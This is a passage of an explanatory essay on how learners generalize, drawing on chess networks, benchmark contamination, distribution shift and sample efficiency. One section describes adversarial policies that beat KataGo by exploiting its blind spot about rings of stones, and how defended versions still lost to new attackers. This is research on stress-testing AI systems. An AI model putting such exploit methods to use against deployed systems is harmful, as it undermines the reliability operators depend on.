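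The two ratings are probably not on the same scale, because people and bots on Lichess rarely play each other and their ratings can drift apart. Ruoss and colleagues offer two further explanations. One is that people resign when they are clearly lost, while bots play on, and the network is bad at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the network may switch between winning plans without completing any of them. When the network's five best moves all had values above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move. That should have reduced the problem, but it also means the network had some help from search in positions it had already won.

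The other explanation is that bots exploit mistakes that people miss. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to bots were due to a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn at the edge of the board. The opponent moved the neighbouring pawn one square forward, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to attack it. The opponent captured the bishop on the next move.

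This is very close to the club player's blunder, since one obvious reply refutes the move. A network that solves 95% of difficult puzzles can still make this mistake, because training minimises average error and such positions may add little to it. I find this explanation the most informative of the three, but the study did not measure how much each contributes to the gap.

### How the amount and variety of data mattered

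Larger networks played better, with diminishing returns. A network with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles, one with 136 million solved 94.5%, and the largest solved 95.4%. In a separate series of smaller experiments, the researchers also varied the amount of data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. With 100,000 or a million games the overfitting disappeared, and more data improved the results at every network size.

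The variety of the training positions mattered as well as their number. The researchers had removed duplicate positions, so a common opening position counted no more than a rare one from the middle of a game. When they put the duplicates back, the share of puzzles that a 9-million-parameter network solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. They suspect that the network saw less variety because common positions kept recurring. If the network were mainly memorizing, more variety would probably not help it much with the puzzles, because almost all of their positions were new to it.

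Networks with more layers, or successive steps of computation, also solved more puzzles. With the total number of parameters held constant, a network with two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles and one with eight solved 79.5%. Doubling the layers to 16 added less than two percentage points. So some of the computation takes several steps, perhaps because the network may have to compute which pieces attack which before it can estimate who is winning.

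### What different positions have in common

A network can judge a new position correctly only if it computes features that the position shares with positions it has seen before. Shannon chose such features himself, but here the network has to find its own.

Psychologists had studied the same question in people long before. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at each position, taken from the middle of a real game. The master put around 16 of about 25 pieces back on the right squares from memory, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Later experiments with more players found that strong players keep a small advantage on random positions.

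Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembers more because he sees familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and not because he has a better memory in general. He remembers a few groups of four or five pieces instead of 20 separate ones. In a second set of nine positions, the master recognised four from games he knew. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the five that were new to him. Knowing the whole position hardly helped, so he must have used parts that recur in many games.

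Chase and Simon's experiment had only three players and tested their memory of positions rather than their judgement of moves. But Chase and Simon also cite earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do. Masters tend to consider good moves from the start, while weaker players spend much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. A master looking at the club player's position would presumably never seriously consider the losing queen move.

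McGrath and colleagues looked for comparable features inside AlphaZero, which was trained without any human games. They tried to predict human chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from a weighted sum of the activity in a single layer of the network. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. Predictions of whether a player could capture the queen were highly accurate and improved over the first few layers. Predictions of a checkmate threat kept improving throughout the network.

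The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value estimates using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. As training went on, the weight for each type settled near the value that beginners learn from books, which nobody had given the program. Material began to influence the estimates early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility did so later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not seen these measurements, compared games between successive versions and noticed that the earliest version lost because it misjudged material in exchanges.

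McGrath and colleagues used the activity of one layer in AlphaZero's network to predict the score Stockfish gives a position before any search. Among the worst errors were 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen, because its search will find it. AlphaZero's network seems to include the capture in its evaluation, which any player must do to recognise a blunder without calculating.

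Such tests show that the network contains the information, but the network might not use it, or might represent something else that usually goes along with it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation of a version of Leela into many small features and checked some of them against the rules of chess. One feature responds when a pawn can capture an enemy piece. In a sample of positions, 97% of its responses were correct, and it responded in 87% of the cases where it should have. After the club player's blunder, with her opponent to move, it would very likely respond to her queen. The researchers then removed individual features and measured how much the probability of each move changed. These changes are evidence that the network uses the features.

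The same method can trace the cause of a mistake. In one position, Leela could checkmate immediately with its queen, but its network gave that move a probability of only 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to the defensive role of one of Leela's own pawns. This is a single case, but it suggests that features which help in most positions can together produce a bad move in an unusual one.

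Some of AlphaZero's concepts have no counterpart in human chess, but people can still learn them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted such concepts from the program and gave example positions to four of the world's best grandmasters, who could then understand and apply the concepts.

### Learning from good moves alone

The ChessBench network was trained on the values of about 29 moves per position, most of them bad. A learner that only copies good play gets much less information about bad moves. Its data labels the best move 1 and every other move 0, so the second-best move gets the same label as one that loses the queen for nothing. If it copies only strong players, its data will also include few positions that follow such a blunder, because strong players seldom make one.

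Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of training a 9-million-parameter network. In the first, the network learns to predict the value of each move. In the second, it learns to predict the value of a position, and chooses a move by comparing the positions that follow. In the third, it learns to imitate Stockfish by predicting only the engine's top-ranked move.

| What the network learns to predict | Puzzles solved | Best move found in test positions | Relative rating with equal data |
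|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 |

The puzzle and best-move results come from networks trained on the same million games. This favours the first method, because each position gives about 29 move values but only one position value or best move. The networks rated in the last column each trained on 40 million examples. With equal numbers of examples, the two value methods were about equal and still about 250 points ahead of imitation, enough to score about 81% against it.

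A learner may not need to see bad moves to recognise them, since the position-value network had no labels for individual moves and did just as well. It did see positions from ordinary online games, though, and many of those must have followed a mistake. It could therefore learn what a lost position looks like and reject any move that leads to one. The imitation network trained on practically the same positions, so the difference between the two networks must come from what they learned about those positions or from how they chose their moves.

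Ruoss and colleagues favour the first possibility. A winning chance contains more information than the name of the best move, and they suspect that imitation would largely catch up if it learned from Stockfish's full ranking of the moves. But the value networks also run about 30 times before each move, while the imitation network runs only once, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

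*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* made a similar comparison with less data. In the stronger of its two sets of networks, the network that predicted move values reached a rating of 1521, compared with 1467 for imitation and 1078 for predicting position values. The move-value network also had many more training examples. The two studies support training on values for all legal moves, but they do not show that predicting values always beats imitation when data is scarce.

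AlphaZero gets its examples of bad moves from its own games. It starts by playing at random, so its first games are full of blunders, and it learns from the results which moves tend to lose. As it improves, it stops making crude mistakes and starts to learn from subtler ones.

### Whether the network is only a copy of Stockfish

All of the ChessBench network's information about good and bad moves came from Stockfish, so one could object that it has not learned any chess and only stores the engine's answers in compressed form.

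The network is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it takes up only 540 megabytes. Recording which of the 128 intervals each of the 15.3 billion answers falls into takes 7 bits per answer, or about 13 gigabytes in total. That is about 25 times the size of the network, without counting the positions that the answers belong to. The network could store all this only if the answers had a great deal of structure, and it would have to learn that structure to do so.

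The unseen positions are stronger evidence. Even if the network had memorized and solved all 133 puzzles whose starting positions were in the training data, it would still have solved 9,407 of the other 9,867, or 95.3%. A lookup table would have had no entry for those starting positions. Stockfish would have found the solutions by searching, but the network did no such search and had no access to Stockfish during the puzzles.

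The objection is right about the source of the knowledge. Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as an approximation of Stockfish, and do not expect this kind of training to produce a player much better than the one it learns from. The approximation is also imperfect. In one game the network gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. The masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish, and one move later the network's evaluation also favoured the opponent.

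Leela learned without such a teacher, by playing games against itself, and its value estimates alone earned a higher rating than the ChessBench network. A network can therefore learn to evaluate positions absent from its training data, whether its training values come from an engine or from the results of games. Those new positions still came from ordinary chess, and many may have differed only slightly from familiar ones, so *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a similar network on less ordinary boards.

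## How new a situation is to the learner

A position from next month's amateur games and a board with three white queens are both new to a chess network, but the network will probably handle the first much better. To judge generalization from a good result on new cases, we need to know whether the learner could have seen those cases before, whether they come from the source it learned from, and how much of what it learned still applies to them.

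### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It raises a score without making the learner better on new cases. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but 30 were in its training data and it memorized all 30 answers. It got 50 of the other 70 right, so its accuracy on new questions is about 71%.

Ruoss and colleagues could count the puzzle positions that also appeared in their training data because they had a complete list of both. Developers train language models on much of the public internet and seldom publish the data, so outsiders usually can't count the overlap. Even a developer who searches the data for the exact wording of a question will miss paraphrases and translations.

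SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a real bug and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it isn't shown. The bugs, repairs and tests are all public, so they may be in the model's training data. A high score therefore may not show that the model can fix unfamiliar bugs.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. For every problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 ask three other models up to 15 rounds of questions to try to get task details from them. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, one of them, needed only a problem's identification number to reproduce details of the description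 and the fix.

The audit also found faults in the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model had failed to solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams, but its tests require a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a correct solution could still fail.

The two faults make each other worse. The audit's percentage amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and any higher score would have to come from lucky guesses or from remembering the original fixes. The best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to a parameter that a later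 version of the software introduced.

These findings prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how many points the models gained from it. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder leaks. Pass rates on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the set too.

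### Questions the learner cannot have seen

The simplest precaution is to test a model on questions written after its training data ends. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *LiveCodeBench*, which records the publication date of every programming problem. One model from the company DeepSeek did markedly worse on one website's problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggested that it had trained on the earlier ones. But recent questions aren't always original, and the later problems may have been harder.

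Test designers can also keep questions or answers secret, as the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles do. The First Proof project asked mathematicians for problems they had solved in their own research but whose proofs they had never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the organizers ran four AI systems in First Proof's second round, and that seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution. Secrecy limits the size of such a test, and thirty expert referees had to grade the answers in this one.

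An easier method is to alter old questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 school word problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the models tested did worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Scores fell much more when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, the added remark was that five were smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five from the total.

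The experiment is mainly of historical interest now, because much stronger models have replaced those it tested. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that some of the variation was no larger than chance would produce, and that the altered problems used bigger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. The effect of adding an irrelevant remark is harder to dismiss, because the remark doesn't change the arithmetic.

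Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took the idea further in *MATH-Perturb*. They made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one in which a small change of wording makes that method fail. On the hard version, OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points. Some of that loss came from the altered problems being more difficult, but the models also applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. This is the same over-generalization as the chess beginner's rule about her queen. Malek and colleagues (2025), cited in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that leading models also often failed on simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did well.

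A model that fails an altered question because the numbers changed had probably memorized the answer. If it fails because the method no longer applies, it may have learned a general method but applied it where it doesn't work.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strictest way to rule out memorized answers is to test a model on unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom lists on a website the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In August 2026, Bloom chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open, and the research organisation Epoch AI made them into a test of 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

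Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a cost of over $220,000 for all attempts.

One of those three is a problem that Erdős dated to 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number in such a set can be. For powers of two, the largest number is half of 2^n, and mathematicians had found sets where it is about 0.22 × 2^n. Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction of 2^n, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below it.

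Adamczewski and Bloom also compared Astra's repeated solutions to the same problem. On a first reading, they judged that its six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of another also used three. A model retrieving one stored solution would be unlikely to vary like this.

A model can't copy a complete solution to an unsolved problem, but it may still have seen every idea it needs. Adamczewski and Bloom, following the mathematician Terence Tao, describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end the model reproduces a known solution, and towards the other it combines known techniques in a way that would count as real research if a person did it. They warn that a small change to an existing method, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem. Combining old ideas to solve a new problem still counts as generalization in this section, where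 the originality of the solution matters less than it does to mathematicians.

The method also depends on the problem being unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. This has happened several times with problems listed as open, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. It is less likely with Bloom's selection, because mathematicians have studied most of these problems for decades.

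Such a test also quickly becomes less useful as its problems are solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems (The Indian Express, *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). Three manuscripts have since been withdrawn (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The release solved many of the problems in Bloom's selection at once. By October 29, people and machines together had solved 17 of the 68 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

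Future models may have these 17 solutions in their training data, and would then need to be tested on the remaining 51 problems. The scores of the first five models are unaffected, because their training data ended before anyone had solved any of the problems. A score of zero does not show that the other four models cannot generalize, since most professional mathematicians would also score zero.

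### Three ways the source can change

A test set predicts the average error on next month's amateur games only if those games come from the same source as the old ones. That source can change in several ways.

Write x for a situation and y for the correct answer. The distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting the two together, and one can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

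P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the situation, and P(x | y) is the probability of each situation given the answer. Researchers classify changes of source by which of these parts changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a network learns to pick the best move from amateur games and then plays in grandmaster tournaments. The mix of positions changes, but the best move in any given position is the same as before. Say the network errs in 50% of closed positions, where pawns block the centre, and in 2% of all others. If closed positions make up 1% of the amateur games, its average error is about 2.5%. If they make up 40% of the grandmaster games, its average error rises to about 21%, even though it gives the same answer in any given position as before.

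With enough information, one can predict this effect from the old data by giving more weight to the situations that become more common:

new risk = average over old cases of loss × P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the example, each closed position would count 40 times as much as before. The formula fails if a situation can occur in the new source but never occurred in the old one, because P_old(x) is then zero. If a network's data contain no board with three queens, we can't find out how it will handle a third queen by weighting the data.

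In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the mix of situations that goes with each answer stays the same. For example, a network might be trained to predict whether a game will end in a draw, using data in which 5% of games are drawn. A certain kind of endgame occurs in 40% of the drawn games and 5% of the others, so the correct estimate of a draw in that endgame is 30%. If the network is then used at a tournament where half of all games are drawn, and the endgame is still as common as before among drawn games and among the others, the correct estimate becomes 89%. The network will keep outputting 30% unless someone corrects it for the new proportion of draws.

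Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same situation has a different correct answer. In antichess, a variant where players try to lose all their pieces and must capture whenever they can, the club player's queen move might be excellent. More games of ordinary chess would only make a learner more confident in the wrong answer. The learner needs some sign of which game it is playing and some experience of the new one.

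The kind of shift depends on what the learner has to predict. The best move in a position is the same for amateurs and masters, but the likely result differs because masters more often turn a small advantage into a win. A change from amateur to master players is therefore a covariate shift for a network that picks moves, and partly a concept shift for one that predicts results.

### Whether every new case is extrapolation

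People often describe handling a moderately new case as interpolation, or filling in between known examples, and handling a very new one as extrapolation, or going beyond them. The distinction is clear when only one quantity varies. Someone who knows the effects of 4 and 6 milligrams of a poison interpolates to estimate the effect of 5 milligrams and extrapolates to estimate the effect of 10.

When each case is described by many quantities, a new case is usually defined as interpolation if it is a weighted average of known cases, with positive weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that new cases almost never fall inside the hull once the data have more than about 100 dimensions, because the number of examples needed to fill the space grows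 exponentially with the number of dimensions. They found this for standard image datasets, on which neural networks still do well.

If extrapolation means going beyond weighted averages of old situations, then every new arrangement of chess pieces is extrapolation, even if it differs from a familiar one by a single pawn. A chess position can be described by 768 numbers, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, where the number is 1 if that piece stands on that square and 0 if it does not. A weighted average of zeros and ones is 1 only if they are all 1, and 0 only if they are all 0. So if a new position were a weighted average of old ones, every old position in the average would have to match it in all 768 numbers, and it would not be new.

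The claim is correct, but the definition puts a shifted pawn and a board full of knights in the same class, so we can't use it to predict which one the learner will handle badly. Balestriero and colleagues similarly concluded that this way of telling interpolation from extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes.

One reply is that we should measure distance in the features a network has learned instead of its raw input. Chollet argues in the 2021 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* that networks generalize by interpolating on a much simpler surface that they find within the data. The queen blunder is consistent with this view, because positions with almost no piece placements in common can still share the feature that a pawn can take the queen.

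Balestriero and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply by repeating their test with the features of trained networks. Most new images still fell outside the convex hull when the test used many features together. This counts against the convex hull as a measure, but not against measuring distance in features, since a case can lie just outside the hull and be very close to known examples.

A more serious difficulty is that the network learned its features from the old data. If nothing in those data required it to represent some property, two positions that differ in this property may have almost identical features. Closeness in learned features therefore predicts that the network will treat a new case like an old one, but not that this treatment will be correct. Checking whether it is correct requires testing the network on cases where the right answer is known.

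### Testing a chess network on strange boards

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a network of 270 million parameters trained on ChessBench positions to imitate Stockfish's best move. The researchers removed from the training data the roughly 0.5% of boards that contained more pieces of some kind than a player starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Such boards can arise in a real game when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece, but the network was trained on none of them.

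They then measured how often the network made legal moves, which nothing forced it to do, and how often its moves were among the three or ten that Stockfish ranked highest in the position.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
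| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Other boards with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Other boards with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Any shuffled starting position | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

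Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, with a few restrictions. The last row comes from artificial boards on which White has two to four rooks and three to 15 knights, while Black has only a king. No legal game can produce more than ten knights for one side.

The network still chose legal moves 90% of the time. A random choice would be legal only about 4% of the time, because the notation can express 1,968 different moves and perhaps 80 of them are legal even on a board crowded with knights. How a knight moves depends only on the knight and its surroundings, and a network that has learned this for two knights can apparently apply it to a dozen.

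In the unusual puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece, which must stay where it is because it shields its own king from attack. In one case, the queen could have given checkmate if moving it had not exposed the king. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, so the network usually followed this rule as well.

It is harder to say whether the network's choice among the legal moves got worse. Its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56.3% on ordinary positions to 2% on the boards with knights and rooks, but agreement is a fair measure only where one move is clearly best. With ten knights against a bare king, dozens of moves may win, so picking a different winning move from Stockfish's does no harm. The figures for this row are close to what random choice among 80 legal moves would give, which is about 1% for the first choice and 13% for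 the top ten. They show that the network's choices no longer tended to match Stockfish's, but not how many of its moves were bad.

Each puzzle was chosen to have only one good move at every step. With extra pieces or same-coloured bishops on the board, agreement on the first move fell by less than three points, and the network fully solved 54.7% of these puzzles, compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones. On other boards with the same unusual features, agreement was about 26 points lower than on ordinary test positions. Much of that larger fall may reflect positions in which several moves win, although puzzles are also more forcing than ordinary play, which may make them easier for the network.

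Looking at the top ten moves avoids this problem, but a random choice would score almost as well as the network. In a shuffled starting position only the pawns and knights can move, which leaves at most 20 legal moves. According to the study, neither Stockfish nor the network advances a pawn by a single square there, so they effectively choose among 12. A random choice among 12 moves would fall in the top ten 83% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the network. The top three is more informative, since chance would give 25% and the network reached 52%. It would be better still to measure how much each move lowers the chance of winning, because that would distinguish a harmless difference in move choice from a blunder.

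### Whole games of unfamiliar chess

To test whether the network could win games as well as agree with Stockfish, the researchers had it play 500 games of ordinary chess and 500 of Chess960 against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating was 214 points above that of the second-weakest Stockfish in ordinary chess but 24 points below it in Chess960, which corresponds to a fall in expected score from about 77% to 47%. Its rating fell by a similar amount relative to each of the other four versions.

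This happened even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game. The network never had to play from the shuffled starting position, only from the positions those moves led to.

On Lichess, however, the same network had nearly the same rating in both games, 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest this is because human opponents rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so they also lose some of their advantage in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way from any starting position. Lichess also rates each variant separately, so the two ratings compare the network with different groups of players. It was better than 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960.

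An earlier network shows a larger drop on the same website. This 9-million-parameter network, the smallest that Ruoss and colleagues rated there, reached 2054 against bots in ordinary chess and reportedly only 1539 in Chess960. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the rating scales are separate. But we would expect a larger drop against bots, since they don't depend on habit the way people do.

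Horde is further from ordinary chess. White has 36 pawns and no king, and wins by checkmate as usual. Black has the normal pieces and wins by capturing everything White has. The network still made legal moves 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black, but it finished last in a tournament against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine with the rules of Horde built in.

For Black the goal itself has changed, which makes this partly a concept shift. The network won 31 of its 250 games as White and, going by the study's table of results, about 45 as Black. The study gives 76 wins as Black, which is actually the total for both colours, and concludes that the network coped better with a new goal than with an army of pawns. But Black had an advantage throughout the tournament, winning about 61% of the games between the engines. The network's wins divide between the colours in nearly the same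 proportion, so they are no evidence that it adapted to the new goal. Capturing pieces is also a good idea in ordinary chess, so a player who had not noticed any change would do it too.

The network still followed the rules of movement almost everywhere, and it kept much of its tactical skill in positions where the unusual pieces left only one good move. It was considerably weaker over whole games, where it had no search to correct a misleading initial evaluation.

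### Go programs and opponents who look for weaknesses

In all these tests, the researchers chose the strange positions without regard to how well the network would handle them. But an opponent has a strong incentive to choose the positions that the network handles worst.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this for the board game Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program that had learned largely by playing against itself and was far stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

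The attacking program exploited one blind spot. In Go, players surround each other's stones to capture them. The program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacking program's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without help from a computer. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

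All of these positions were legal, and the rules and the goal had not changed, so this was a covariate shift. KataGo also searched ahead, so search alone does not protect a program that misjudges the resulting positions. Such rings are rare when strong programs play each other, so misjudging them had hardly hurt KataGo's results in training.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. They trained a version of KataGo against a succession of new attackers and built a program on a different type of network. The defences helped against known attacks, but new attackers trained against each defended program won between 78% and 91% of their games.

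Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. The defended programs had seen many rings in training and had learned to deal with those particular kinds, but not the general rule that a ring of stones, like any other group, needs adjacent empty points to survive. Pelrine could explain that rule in a few sentences.

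## How much experience is needed to learn

A beginner at Go would probably need only Pelrine's few sentences about rings of stones, while the defended versions of KataGo trained on many such rings and still misjudged new ones. The beginner and KataGo differ in sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

Sample efficiency is different from generalization, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two chess players reject bad moves equally often in positions that are new to both, but one learned from 3,000 games and the other from 10 million. They generalize equally well, although the second needed about 3,300 times as much experience. A test on new positions can't show this difference in experience, because it measures the players only after they have learned.

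### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a learner's performance changes with experience. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* traces such curves back to 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how quickly people forget what they have memorized. In 1936, the engineer T. Wright found one in aircraft factories, where each doubling of total output cut the labour per plane by the same fraction.

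On a plot of error against amount of experience, the horizontal distance between two learners' curves shows the difference in their sample efficiency. If one learner reaches an average error of 5 points after 1,000 games and another after 20,000, the first is 20 times more sample-efficient at that level. The ratio may differ at other error levels, and the curves can cross.

The shape of a curve reveals less about the learner than one might expect. In the simplest model in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, a learner masters each situation the first time it meets it and never forgets. If situation k occurs with probability p_k, the learner has not yet met it after t trials with probability (1 − p_k)^t. The chance that it has already mastered the next situation is therefore

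L(t) = 1 − [p₁(1 − p₁)^t + p₂(1 − p₂)^t + …]

With 100 equally common situations, this chance reaches 63% after 100 trials and 99% after about 460. If instead ten common situations make up 90% of trials and a thousand rare ones share the remaining 10%, the same learner reaches 90% after 100 trials but needs about 23,000 to reach 99%. This 50-fold increase is due entirely to the change in the learner's surroundings.

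This learner is a lookup table, and the paper acknowledges that its model leaves out generalization. A learner that can apply what it learned in common situations to rare ones will need less experience. But the example shows why it is hard to compare how much experience two learners needed unless both faced the same task and the same mix of cases, which people and language models almost never do.

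### Counting words

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, compares how much language people and AI models learn from in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to about 200 million by adulthood (18 years of 16-hour days is about 105,000 hours). The most advanced language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference.

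A ratio of a million is near the top of the range. The ratio is 50,000 for 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for 100 trillion, and it reaches a million at 200 trillion. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and Alibaba 36 trillion for Qwen 3, which give ratios of 75,000 and 180,000. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens, so the ratios in words are somewhat lower, but still very large.

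But the ratio compares how much experience a person and a model have had, not how much each needed to reach the same level. Part of a language model's training data goes into learning dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows. Ilya Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. If he is right, each is ahead of the other in one respect, so no single ratio describes their sample efficiency.

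Patel's other main example is driving, where human and machine skill are easier to compare. A teenager learns in about 20 hours. Even counting all 16 years of earlier life as practice, he estimates that this is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles without a driver, or about 7 million hours at 30 miles an hour, which is about 70 times as much. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at the same speed is roughly 3,600 times as much. His estimate therefore fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's road miles, although Waymo also trains in simulation. Neither total is the amount of data the company trained on.

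### How much data a larger model could save

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so perhaps people learn from less because their brains are bigger. Patel replies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. He doesn't show the calculation, but it follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

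L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having too little data. The researchers estimated E, A, B, α and β from many training runs.

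Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who wants a model 1% larger must use about 1% less data. In the best split, that exchange no longer helps. A 1% increase in N lowers the parameter term by about α%, and a 1% cut in D raises the data term by about β%, so at the optimum

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which the data term alone equals the old total:

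B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a saving of about 8.5 times. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found problems with the original fit and re-estimated the exponents as about 0.348 and 0.366, which reduces the saving to 7.1 times. Patel's factor of ten is therefore slightly too high. A model with 20 times as many parameters, enough to match the brain's synapses by Patel's figures, would need only 4.5 times less data by the original fit and 4.1 times less by the new one. Both reductions are very small compared with a gap of 50,000 times or more.

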